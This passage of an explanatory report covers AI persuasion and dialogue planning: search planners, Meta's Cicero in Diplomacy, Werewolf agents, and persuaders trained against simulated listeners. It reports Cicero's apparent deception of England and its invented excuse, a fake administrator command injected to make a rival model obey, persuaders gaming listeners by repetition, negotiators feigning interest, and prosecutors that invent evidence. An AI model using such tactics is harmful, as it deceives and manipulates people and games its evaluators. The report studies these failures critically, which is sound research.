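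Zhang and colleagues also compared their chatbots with human operators from an earlier study. One of the largest differences was for Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers. Human operators persuaded 93% of the people playing Ross, while the chatbots persuaded only 50%. Ross needed someone to send a vehicle, but the chatbots often wrote plausible messages without firmly arranging one, a problem that better planning of the rhetoric wouldn't have fixed.

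### The cost of searching before each reply

In GDP-Zero, a search of ten simulations takes about 250 short outputs from the language model for the priors and values, plus all the simulated messages. Over a conversation with ten replies, a person would wait almost six minutes in total at 35 seconds a reply, or about two hours at 740 seconds a reply. Hadoux and colleagues' chatbot answered in 0.5 to 5 seconds despite running 1,000 simulations, because it didn't have to generate text.

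Faster models and parallel computing will shorten these times, and Yu and colleagues also suggest reusing parts of the tree from one turn to the next. DPDP saves time by using a quick trained policy in familiar situations and searching only in unfamiliar ones.

Another solution is to search during training. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) describes a program that writes several candidate replies at each turn, simulates the next few turns after each one and has an evaluator score the results. The program compares the scored replies and uses the comparisons to train the language model, which can then answer at normal speed. This resembles the way AlphaZero trains its network to predict the results of its own searches. Searching during training would cost a company with millions of users far less than searching before every reply, but it could also build the simulated listener's errors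 into the model.

### Whether stronger models leave less for search to add

A stronger language model is more likely to propose a good message on its first attempt, which leaves less for search to improve. But it should also simulate listeners and estimate values more accurately, which makes search more useful. In chess, search added only 286 rating points to Schultz and colleagues' already strong model, but no comparable measurement exists for conversation.

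In Yu and colleagues' tests, GDP-Zero raised the win rate against human replies by 7.4 points with Codex and by 3.9 points with ChatGPT. This difference is weak evidence that search adds less to a stronger model, because ChatGPT was already winning 87% of the time and had little room to improve. Measured by the odds of winning, the gain was slightly larger with ChatGPT (a factor of 1.5) than with Codex (1.4).

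Wang and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that search can make up for a weak model. With NRPA-GD, a 0.6-billion-parameter model negotiated prices almost as good as GPT-4o-mini's. But the same model simulates both sides, so it may have been bargaining with an equally weak seller. The small model also couldn't finish the emotional-support task within the turn limit.

All of these planners ran on models that were small or are now old. Current reasoning models can compare several approaches in writing before they answer, so a separate planner might repeat work the model has already done. Thirty-five seconds of ordinary reasoning might improve a reply as much as ten simulated conversations do, so a fair test would give the model the same computing time with and without the planner.

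## Cicero and later agents that plan and talk in games

Most results for dialogue planners come from simulated listeners or AI judges. A board game gives a firmer result, because the rules determine who has won and the human players are trying to beat the program. The board game Diplomacy also depends on free conversation. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders at the same time. A unit that attacks with no more support than the defender usually fails, so players need help from each other's units. But agreements aren't binding, and an ally who promised support may attack instead.

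### How Cicero plans and writes

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's agent for the game. Cicero learned from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy, about a third of which included conversation, for a total of 12.9 million messages. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The team had already used self-play, with no human data, to train a program for a version of Diplomacy without conversation. It was superhuman with two players but did poorly against several people, because it had learned conventions that human allies didn't share. Cicero therefore stays close to human play at almost every step.

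Cicero first predicts every player's orders. A model trained on human games uses the board and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each set of orders. On its own, this model is easily misled by false messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give an example in which it assigned a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the model assigned an 85% probability to Belgium. People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one.

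A planner corrects these predictions. It assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people do. It balances the two by penalizing departures from human-like play, using the same formula that limits how far reinforcement learning moves a language model from its starting point. Cicero's predictions allow for players with a weak penalty, who calculate their best move, as well as players with a strong one, who follow habit and earlier agreements. To evaluate a combination of orders, the planner simulates one turn and uses a value network to estimate each player's expected share of the final score. This network learned from self-play that was kept close to human play, and it doesn't take the conversations as input.

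Cicero then chooses its own orders a to maximise

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected share of the final score if it plays orders a, and τ(a) is the probability the imitation model assigns to those orders given the conversation so far.

Cicero passes its chosen orders to the language model as part of an *intent*, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For the other player, Cicero considers orders that the player is fairly likely to give and that a person might plausibly propose, then picks the ones that help Cicero most. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and the intent has Austria supporting Italy's move into Bulgaria, Cicero might ask Austria for that support and offer something in return. Cicero recomputes the intent whenever it sends or receives a message.

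The language model learned to follow intents by training on human messages, each labelled with another model's prediction of what the two players would do if the conversation ended there. Experts judged Cicero's messages in 126 game situations. With intents, 93% of the messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version given the board state but no intents. The share rated as high quality rose from 29% to 37%. The experts' ratings suggest that the planner improved the messages as well as the moves.

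Several filters check each draft before Cicero sends it. In live games, 16 classifiers trained to detect nonsense together rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter removes messages that would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely.

Cicero's filter closest to a search for persuasive text scores eight drafts of a message. For each draft, it predicts how the recipient would play after reading it and calculates Cicero's expected score. If the scores differ enough, it discards the worst three drafts and picks one of the other five at random. On average, that choice is at the 67th percentile of the model's output, the same as choosing the better of two drafts. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would discard drafts only about 15% of the time, because they wanted to prevent blunders, such as telling Turkey about an attack on Turkey, without restricting the conversation too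 much.

### What the league results measure

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and nobody told them that a particular game included an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Diplomacy has seven players, so equally skilled players would average 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

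These scores don't show how much conversation helped, because the researchers didn't enter a silent version of Cicero in the league. They did compare the orders Cicero would have given before any talk in a turn with the orders it gave afterwards. Conversation made Cicero better at coordinating, raising the number of support moves that players successfully coordinated with each other from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, but human players managed 3.5.

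Conversation appears far more important in tests against simulated opponents. Against six agents that imitated human players, Cicero averaged 32.0% with conversation and 13.7% without it. But removing the intents and all the filters didn't lower the score (35.5%), and a setting that sent about four times as many messages raised it to 50.4%. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators had learned to associate frequent friendly messages with friendly behaviour, so Cicero could win them over by writing more, and a search trained against them would have learned to do the same. Against six copies of Cicero, which also plan, the version that sent more messages scored only 15.7%, close to an equal share among the seven players.

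### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", for three main reasons. First, Cicero's messages start from the orders it plans to give in the current turn. Second, the model that labelled the training messages with intents learned from a "truthful" subset of human games, which left out the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. The program identified these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" on the next turn. Third, the filter for contradictory messages removes some drafts that don't match the plan.

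In the test used to calibrate the filter, only 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted their intent, and the filter caught 13 of them (65%).

The team defended the claim in a public question session on 8 December 2022. Writing as MetaAI_Official, the team said that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that Cicero doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

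Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after reading the game transcripts. Their definition of deception, like Jones and Bergen's, doesn't require intent. They describe four incidents, and Cicero's design suggests different explanations for them.

The most serious example of deception comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the plan with Germany before the promise to England.

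A change of plan doesn't explain that order of events well. The language model's input also included Cicero's conversations with all the other players, so the agreement with Germany was available when it wrote to England. But an intent is a list of orders, which can't easily express a promise to help *if* someone invades, so the honesty controls may have missed it. According to its designers, Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, so the planner also had no way to work out that gaining England's trust now would make a later attack easier. The intent attached to the message would help to settle the matter, because if it already contained the attack, the message contradicted Cicero's own plan.

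In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and later attacked Russia. Cicero may have made both agreements honestly and then changed its plan, but its design made such changes likely. Suppose that, after the conversation, the imitation model assigns 50 times more probability to keeping an agreement than to breaking it. In the formula for Cicero's orders, this adds only 0.003 · ln 50, or about 0.012, in favour of keeping the agreement, so Cicero would break it for any gain above 1.2 percentage points of the final score.

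The value estimate adds little protection, because the value network doesn't take the promise as input, so it can't predict how angry Russia will be. Promises about later turns are weaker still, because they aren't based on search. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the rest of the intent.

After the attack, Russia asked why Austria had turned on it. Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray Austria first. Cicero's language model receives planned orders, called intents, but not the planner's reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues say these intents can't properly control how Cicero explains its actions. The explanation could be accurate, but it could also be something a human player would typically say.

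In the last incident, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The model invented details about its personal life because human players chat about theirs. The researchers knew this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it. The reply was false and may have made the player trust Cicero more, but it came from imitating human players, not from planning.

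Only the North Sea incident therefore looks like planned deceit, and the transcript alone doesn't prove that the planner was trying to make England believe something false. Meta's defence is still too generous, because a player who relies on Cicero's word is let down just as badly by a change of plan as by planned deceit, and Cicero had no step for warning an ally that its plan had changed. When the paper appeared in the journal *Patterns*, the Missoula Current quoted Park as saying that Cicero was "systematically deceiving the human players", but four selected incidents can't show how often this happened.

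### Winning without persuading

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word and how often it changed people's plans. The study covered 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The players knew they were facing a bot, but not which powers it controlled. Before each negotiation, they entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected.

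Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This overstates its advantage somewhat, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. The results for individual powers are more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, while people averaged 1.0. As France, Cicero averaged 7.7 and people averaged 6.7, and as Italy they were nearly equal.

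A program translated the messages into game actions. It counted a commitment as broken when a player promised an order but didn't give it. It counted persuasion as successful when a player hadn't been planning an order but gave it after another player suggested it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
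| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with each other about twice as often as Cicero did with them. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered persuasion.

Part of the difference may come from distrust. Players became quite good at identifying the bot. Their F-score, which penalizes both missed bots and false accusations, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. A player who suspects that France is a bot may ignore a suggestion they would accept from a person. Players also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of Cicero's messages from the effect of knowing that a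 bot wrote them.

The figures for broken commitments partly support Meta's claim, but the measurement is rough. In a check of the method, only 51% of the messages it flagged contained a broken commitment, and it missed 29% of the messages that did contain one. It also looked for promises of specific moves, so it could miss a betrayed alliance. It handles commitments like the North Sea promise badly. Cicero may break fewer small promises than people do and still betray allies in ways this method can't detect.

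Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, which is the reverse of the measured pattern. But they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could communicate and four stayed silent. The three exchanged ordinary messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games. With the best type of communication, they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres. Copies of Cicero therefore gain little from talking to each other, but people may respond differently.

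A win in Diplomacy can come from better tactics, better predictions or more persuasive messages. Cicero uses conversation to predict what people will do, so it can benefit from talking to a player without changing that player's mind. If England tells Cicero that its fleet will stay at home, for example, Cicero can safely attack somewhere else without having persuaded England of anything. An experiment on persuasion therefore has to compare what the listener planned before the conversation with what they did afterwards, or compare a program that talks with a silent version of it.

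Cicero's weak persuasion isn't strong evidence that search can't produce persuasive text, because the program searched extensively over moves but very little over wording. A version that wrote hundreds of drafts and sent the one that most changed the recipient's predicted orders might have persuaded more people, or it might have exploited errors in the predictions, as the talkative version did with the imitators.

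### General language models at the same table

Later agents have needed less special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that presents the board in text, lists the legal orders and lets an ordinary language model negotiate and play. The program calculates each unit's nearest enemies and shortest paths, but the model chooses the orders and writes the messages. Models with 24 billion parameters can finish whole games with this program. Larger models generally did better. The game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders.

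Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, won three of ten games with basic instructions and nine of ten with instructions that strongly encouraged attacking. These games used no separate planner like Cicero's, so they show how much instructions can affect results but don't measure what search adds.

Conversation may have weakened the play of one of the strongest players, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It stayed on good terms with other powers while its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. When they reran the test without conversation, o3's lead over another model, Kimi-K2, grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. Only the second lead was statistically significant. Judging by the published p-values, the difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

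The same team tested persuasion directly. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a particular method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy, which had almost no effect. Inserting a fake administrator's command that ordered the other player to obey succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest appeal, and improved relations more than twice as much.

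The listeners were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and success meant that a listener changed its label for Turkey, whether or not it changed its orders. A search that practised on Mistral-Small would probably find the fake system command, because nothing else worked as well, even though few people would obey such a command from a rival in a board game. The experiment shows how an optimiser can end up selecting deceptive messages when its simulated listener is easier to fool than to convince.

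### Games of hidden roles

Diplomacy players can see every army on the board, but other games reward players for concealing information, and programs have learned to do this without words. Park and colleagues describe Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding, and AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that learned to send troops toward one place to distract from an attack elsewhere. Both were trained to win, and misleading opponents helped them do so.

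In hidden-role games, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others have to identify them from what they say and how they vote. Players mislead each other mainly through conversation. Language models can play the hostile role without a separate search. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 "killed" other players and convinced the survivors that it was innocent, apparently needing only a suitable instruction and the ability to imitate human liars.

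*Strategist* (2024), by Jonathan Light and colleagues, adds search at two levels. At the upper level, a language model proposes strategies, tests them in self-play and revises the ones that look promising. At the lower level, Monte Carlo tree search uses the resulting strategy to choose moves. In The Resistance: Avalon, where hidden traitors try to sabotage the group's missions, the upper level also repeatedly revises a written guide that the model consults before it speaks. These revisions improve the talk, but the tree search does not compare possible sentences by their effect on the other players.

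In Werewolf, the werewolves secretly kill a villager each night, and everyone debates by day whom to vote out. Statements in the debate are among the main moves, so a planner can't rely as easily on imitation to produce the talk. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization* (2025) groups free-form statements into a limited number of strategies, such as claiming a role or accusing someone. An algorithm from game theory calculates how often to use each strategy, and further training makes the language model speak accordingly. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

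This method optimises both the votes and the talk, and the resulting agents beat earlier Werewolf programs. It comes closer than Cicero to applying AlphaZero's approach to conversation, because each round of training teaches the improved strategy to the model that speaks. When the agent is a werewolf, its objective is openly to deceive. But success against other programs, like Cicero's against the imitators, may not carry over to games with people.

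## Training persuaders by self-play and reinforcement learning

The Werewolf agents do not need a planner when they speak, because training has already built the better strategy into the language model. This avoids long waits like GDP-Zero's, but the effect is also harder to confine.

A habit learned in training is stored in the model's parameters, so it can appear wherever people use the model, whereas a planner affects only the conversations in which someone runs it. Suppose the gym later uses its assistant to answer questions about injuries. The assistant may play down a sore knee even when the member isn't trying to cancel, because in the practice conversations, members who stopped exercising tended to leave.

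Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, measured how far such habits can spread. They trained small language models only on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a simple negotiation game, then gave them eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics and science. One 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%. The researchers found examples of the same habits, such as working through cases one at a time, in both the games and the mathematics. A habit of pressing people to agree might spread in the same way, but these tests didn't measure persuasion.

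### Why self-play suits opposed interests

SPIRAL's training is close to AlphaZero's, but without the tree search. One model plays both sides, with an instruction specifying which side it is on, and receives a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of the game. The opponent improves whenever the model does, so the games stay difficult. A fixed opponent is less useful because the model can learn that opponent's weaknesses and stop improving.

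Playing both sides causes a technical problem when one side has an advantage. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b of the reward R for each game and each side, and train on the difference:

A = R − b

If the first player's average is +0.3 and the second player's is −0.3, a win counts as +0.7 for the first and +1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left their reasoning passages empty, which the researchers call "thinking collapse".

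In a zero-sum game, the two copies have no reason to cooperate. The rules also decide who has won, so the copies can't gain by agreeing on a private meaning for a word. Persuasion lacks both safeguards. A second copy of the gym's assistant could play the member, but the designer would have to choose what to reward it for. If it were rewarded for agreeing, both copies would do best if it agreed at once, whatever the persuader said. If it were rewarded for refusing, it could refuse everything, and the persuader would learn nothing. Rewarding it for reaching the correct belief would be better, but that requires questions with known answers, and "should I keep my gym membership?" doesn't have one.

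The copies can also drift away from ordinary language. If both benefit from a deal, the reward doesn't require their words to keep the usual meanings. They might settle on "blue blue" as an offer of two hats, which no one else would understand. Even when the words keep their normal meanings, two copies can develop tactics or conventions that work only on each other, as happened with the self-taught Diplomacy program that preceded Cicero.

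### A negotiator that practised on an imitation of people

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook encountered this drift in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). In their task, two players exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totaling 10 points for the whole collection, and both score zero if they don't reach a deal. The researchers trained a small network to imitate 5,808 such negotiations between people. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using its final score as the reward.

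When Lewis and colleagues updated both negotiators, the agents' messages diverged from human language. They therefore froze one copy of the imitator and trained only the other against it. After every four updates toward a higher score, they made one toward imitating people, which kept the agent's language closer to ordinary English. Some drift remained. The network's *perplexity* on human messages, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among at each point, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect different negotiating choices instead of worse language.

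They also built a version that searches before it answers. It drafts ten messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sends the message with the highest average score. This allows a direct comparison between optimising through training and optimising through search. All four versions negotiated with the frozen imitator and with people on Mechanical Turk, who were told they were dealing with another person.

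| Version | Score against imitator | Score against people | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Search | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the imitation model it had practised on, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The imitation model was too willing to compromise, so hard bargaining worked well against it, but negotiations with people more often ended without a deal. With both methods, the agent averaged 8.0 points per deal and made a deal 57% of the time, for an overall average of 4.6. Lewis and colleagues claim that their trained agents outperformed imitation in negotiations with people. This is true of completed deals, but not when failed negotiations count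 as zero, as the rules of the task require.

Search alone gave the best overall result with people, even though it used the same imperfect imitator to simulate them. One possible reason is that search chose among only ten drafts from a model that still wrote like a person, while training could change the whole model to produce whatever made the imitator give in. The trained agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so they could concede them later.

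### Training against a fixed listener

Later persuasion studies have mostly kept Lewis and colleagues' setup, in which one model learns while the other stays fixed. The persuader is trained by reinforcement learning against a simulated listener that never gets better at resisting, so this is not self-play in AlphaZero's sense.

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of human debates. A language model plays the listener and rates each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader sends one message, or three with the listener responding after each, and gets a higher reward the further the listener's final rating moves toward the persuader's side. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader on about 2,700 examples, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the listener, and tested it on 475 examples. They also tested it with two listeners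 that weren't used in training.

| Listener | Small persuader before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

The figures are average shifts on the seven-point scale after three messages. The gain against the training listener almost doubled, but only from 0.21 to 0.38 of a point. With a single message, it went from −0.01 to 0.03, a negligible change. DeepSeek-R1 moved the same listener more than three times as far without any training on this task, so using a more capable model mattered much more here than optimising a weak one.

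The choice of listener also mattered more than the training. Switching the listener from Llama to Mistral raised the untrained persuader's score by 1.13 points, almost seven times the improvement from training against Llama. Training helped with the unfamiliar listeners too, so Cheng and You conclude that the persuader hadn't simply learned to exploit Llama. That is reasonable, but three chatbots trained on similar text may share weaknesses that people don't have.

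None of the results in the table involved a human listener. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to read transcripts and judge whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable.

### Credit for each turn

As with AlphaGo's practice games, rewarding the model at the end of a successful conversation makes it more likely to use each of its messages again, including one that nearly drove the member away. A value estimate helps identify which messages worked. If the estimated chance of success rises from 20% to 50% after a message and the member's reply, that message probably helped, regardless of how the conversation ends.

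DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to train a model to produce such estimates even for half-finished mathematical solutions. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* gets them from the simulated listener. After each of the listener's replies, a program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the program takes the probability that the listener's network assigns to "yes" as the next word and subtracts the probability of "no", without waiting for a written answer. The average of the three differences is the belief B, which lies between −1 and +1. The program then discards the copy, so the questions never enter the real conversation.

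The reward for a turn is half the change in B. In one test scenario, a laboratory manager asks the head of the lab, who dislikes pressure of any kind, to register a study plan and repeat an experiment before submitting an important paper.

| Turn | What the persuader did | Belief B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked about the concern | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Presented the plan as a matter of credibility | −0.98 | 0.01 |
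| 3 | Offered a concrete 30-day plan | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Left the decision to the head | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Described it as a shared choice | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An early question may bring no immediate reward but still make a later message possible. Training therefore credits each message with the changes from its own turn onward, compared with the average turn in similar conversations. Before this comparison, the opening question receives a credit of 1.00 and the last message 0.03.

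These readings stand in for a value estimate because they usually predict the result. About 88% of the time, a conversation that ended in full acceptance has a higher total belief change than one that didn't. The readings also need no extra model, because the listener is already running. But B measures how the listener feels about the persuader and the proposal now, whereas a true value estimate would predict whether the listener will commit. The readings barely distinguish full acceptance from conditional acceptance, such as "yes, if I see it in writing". Between two such conversations, the one with full acceptance has the higher total only 62% of the time.

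### What per-turn rewards achieved

The researchers therefore added rewards at the end of each conversation: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. Another model also scored the persuader's strategy. The persuader had 4 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model played the listeners. Each listener had a hidden description of why it would resist. The results below come from 120 new scenarios.

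| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional | No decision | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of reward | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Trained on end rewards only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on belief changes only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Same small model before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |

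Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, was the best of the models that had no training for this task. Unlike in Cheng and You's experiment, optimisation made a weak model much more persuasive than stronger ones. The gain came mainly from bringing undecided listeners to a decision, and refusals also became more common. The trained persuader typically asked about the listener's concerns first and then offered specific plans, as a competent salesperson would. The instructions given to all the persuaders advised them to ask first, so this strategy did not originate in training.

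Part of the benefit came from being able to learn from more conversations. The training program ran each scenario four times and compared the results. With end rewards alone, all four attempts got the same score in 21% of cases, so the model could not learn which attempt was better. The belief changes usually still differed between those attempts, which gave the model something to learn from.

Too much weight on belief made the persuader worse, an example of overoptimisation. The researchers multiplied the per-turn rewards by a number λ. The best versions reached full acceptance in 35.8% of scenarios at λ = 0, 52.5% at 0.5 and 30.0% at 1. At λ = 1, the listener's final belief was as high as at 0.5, but many conversations stopped short of a commitment. Open questions raised the belief reward most but had no clear effect on acceptance, while spelling out who would do what, and when, helped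 acceptance most but was the worst move for the belief reward. Between steps 60 and 80 of training with λ = 1, acceptance rose in the practice scenarios but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% in new ones.

The researchers trained only one model for each value of λ, so some of the gap between 52.5% and 35.8% could be due to chance in training. They also picked the best version of each model using the same 120 scenarios on which they report results, which probably makes all the trained models look a little better than they are.

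The researchers tested the same persuader on 60 of the scenarios with listeners played by two models it had not trained with, to see whether its skill carried over. It won full acceptance from 75% of the listeners played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% of those played by the model used in training. It also beat the three untrained persuaders with all three listener models, so its skill was not specific to one model.

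Success with particular types of listener was less stable. Some characters were described as resisting because the proposal threatened their identity, in descriptions hidden from the persuader. They were the easiest to persuade when the training listener played them (65%), but the hardest when Claude Haiku 4.5 did (30%). Each figure covers only about 20 conversations, but the reversal suggests that the results depend heavily on the model playing the character, not just on the psychology described. None of these tests used human listeners.

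### How simulated listeners differ from people

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded how real listeners changed their minds during 255 conversations by having them rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after each message. In most of the conversations, GPT-5 tried to persuade the listener of a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". In an analysis of 84 of these conversations, the listeners fell into two groups. On average, 44 of them moved about 4 points and the other 40 moved about 44 points, with a large shift early on and then a partial return.

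The simulated listener in *Implicit Beliefs* changed its mind more abruptly. About 83% of its yes-or-no readings were above 0.95 or below −0.95, so it tended to jump from near-certain rejection to near-certain approval. The scales aren't directly comparable, but a persuader that practises on such a listener may learn to look for a single decisive message, even though no such message exists for many people.

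Moore and colleagues then tested simulated listeners with a deliberately poor persuader, which only repeated that the claim was true or false. An ordinary language model playing the listener changed its belief more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's belief stayed at about 0.03 with GPT-5 but rose from 0.03 to 0.92 with repetition. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, including several leading commercial models, repetition came second with this listener and first with another version of the listener.

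A persuader trained against either listener could therefore earn high rewards by repeating itself. Designers can block this trick, as in *Implicit Beliefs*, where the listener has instructions to end conversations that go in circles, but designers can't block tricks they don't know about. The repetition test used only simulated listeners, though people would probably respond better to arguments than to a single sentence repeated four times.

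Moore and colleagues also built a listener with an explicit set of beliefs, linked by probabilities in a *Bayesian network*. For instance, if the listener believes that short videos reduce attention, it is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model divides each message into separate claims, a program adjusts the linked beliefs, and the language model writes the reply. Repetition ranked last with this listener. An AI judge scored the listener's behaviour 81 out of 100 for being human-like, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulation.

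The evidence that it predicts individual people better is much weaker. Its average error in reproducing particular participants' beliefs was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for both alternatives. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result and leave open whether persuaders that do well in simulation would also persuade people. Their experiment gives stronger evidence that simulated listeners differ in which persuaders they rate as persuasive than that any one of these listeners is accurate.

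Another approach is to train against several kinds of listener, so that the persuader can't rely on one kind of response. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with trials from the Old Bailey and formulas from research on human judgement. One of them changes Bayes's rule by adding two exponents:

P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)^β · P(guilty)^α

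With α = β = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Someone with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs.

Suppose the judge who starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 hears evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Bayes's rule takes her to 0.56, so she convicts. With β = 0.5 she reaches only 0.43 and acquits, while with β = 2 she reaches 0.79. A persuader that has practised only on Bayesian judges might stop there, even though a cautious judge with β = 0.5 would still acquit.

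The larger language models could roughly follow such formulas when instructed to, but the small ones couldn't. Cheng and colleagues trained the small ones with a reward for coming close to the belief the formula gives. This reduced one model's average error from 0.237 to 0.175 for parameter values outside the training range. Persuaders trained against a mixture of listeners produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian listeners, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. The improvement is modest, and again nobody tested the persuaders on people. The closest link to human behaviour is a comparison with historical verdicts. The stronger models matched these verdicts more often when they used formulas fitted to each judge than written descriptions of the judge.

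Influence between language models also varies widely across cases. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasion had a significant positive effect in 29 of 50 combinations of persuader, target and setting, none of which included a human listener.

Of these trained agents, only Lewis and colleagues' negotiator faced people, and its advantage over a model trained to imitate people disappeared when the score included failed negotiations. It was a tiny model that practised against a crude imitation of the people it would face, so a current persuader could well do better. Researchers have since begun to run the much larger experiments needed to train persuaders and test them on people.

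## What optimising for belief shift does to honesty

Most experiments with trained persuaders measured how much the listener's beliefs changed, but not whether the persuader's claims were true. The Old Bailey experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* measured both. Training on belief shift made the prosecutors much more convincing, but they also began to invent evidence.

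### Inventing evidence for a jury

Each trial comes with a numbered list of evidence that the prosecutor can see and the juror can't. An AI judge counted a claim as fabricated if it added a specific, checkable fact, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that was in neither the list nor the description of the charge. Exaggerated conclusions from real evidence didn't count. Fabrication is harder to measure in an open debate about, say, tuition fees, because the judge would have to know which claims about the world are true.

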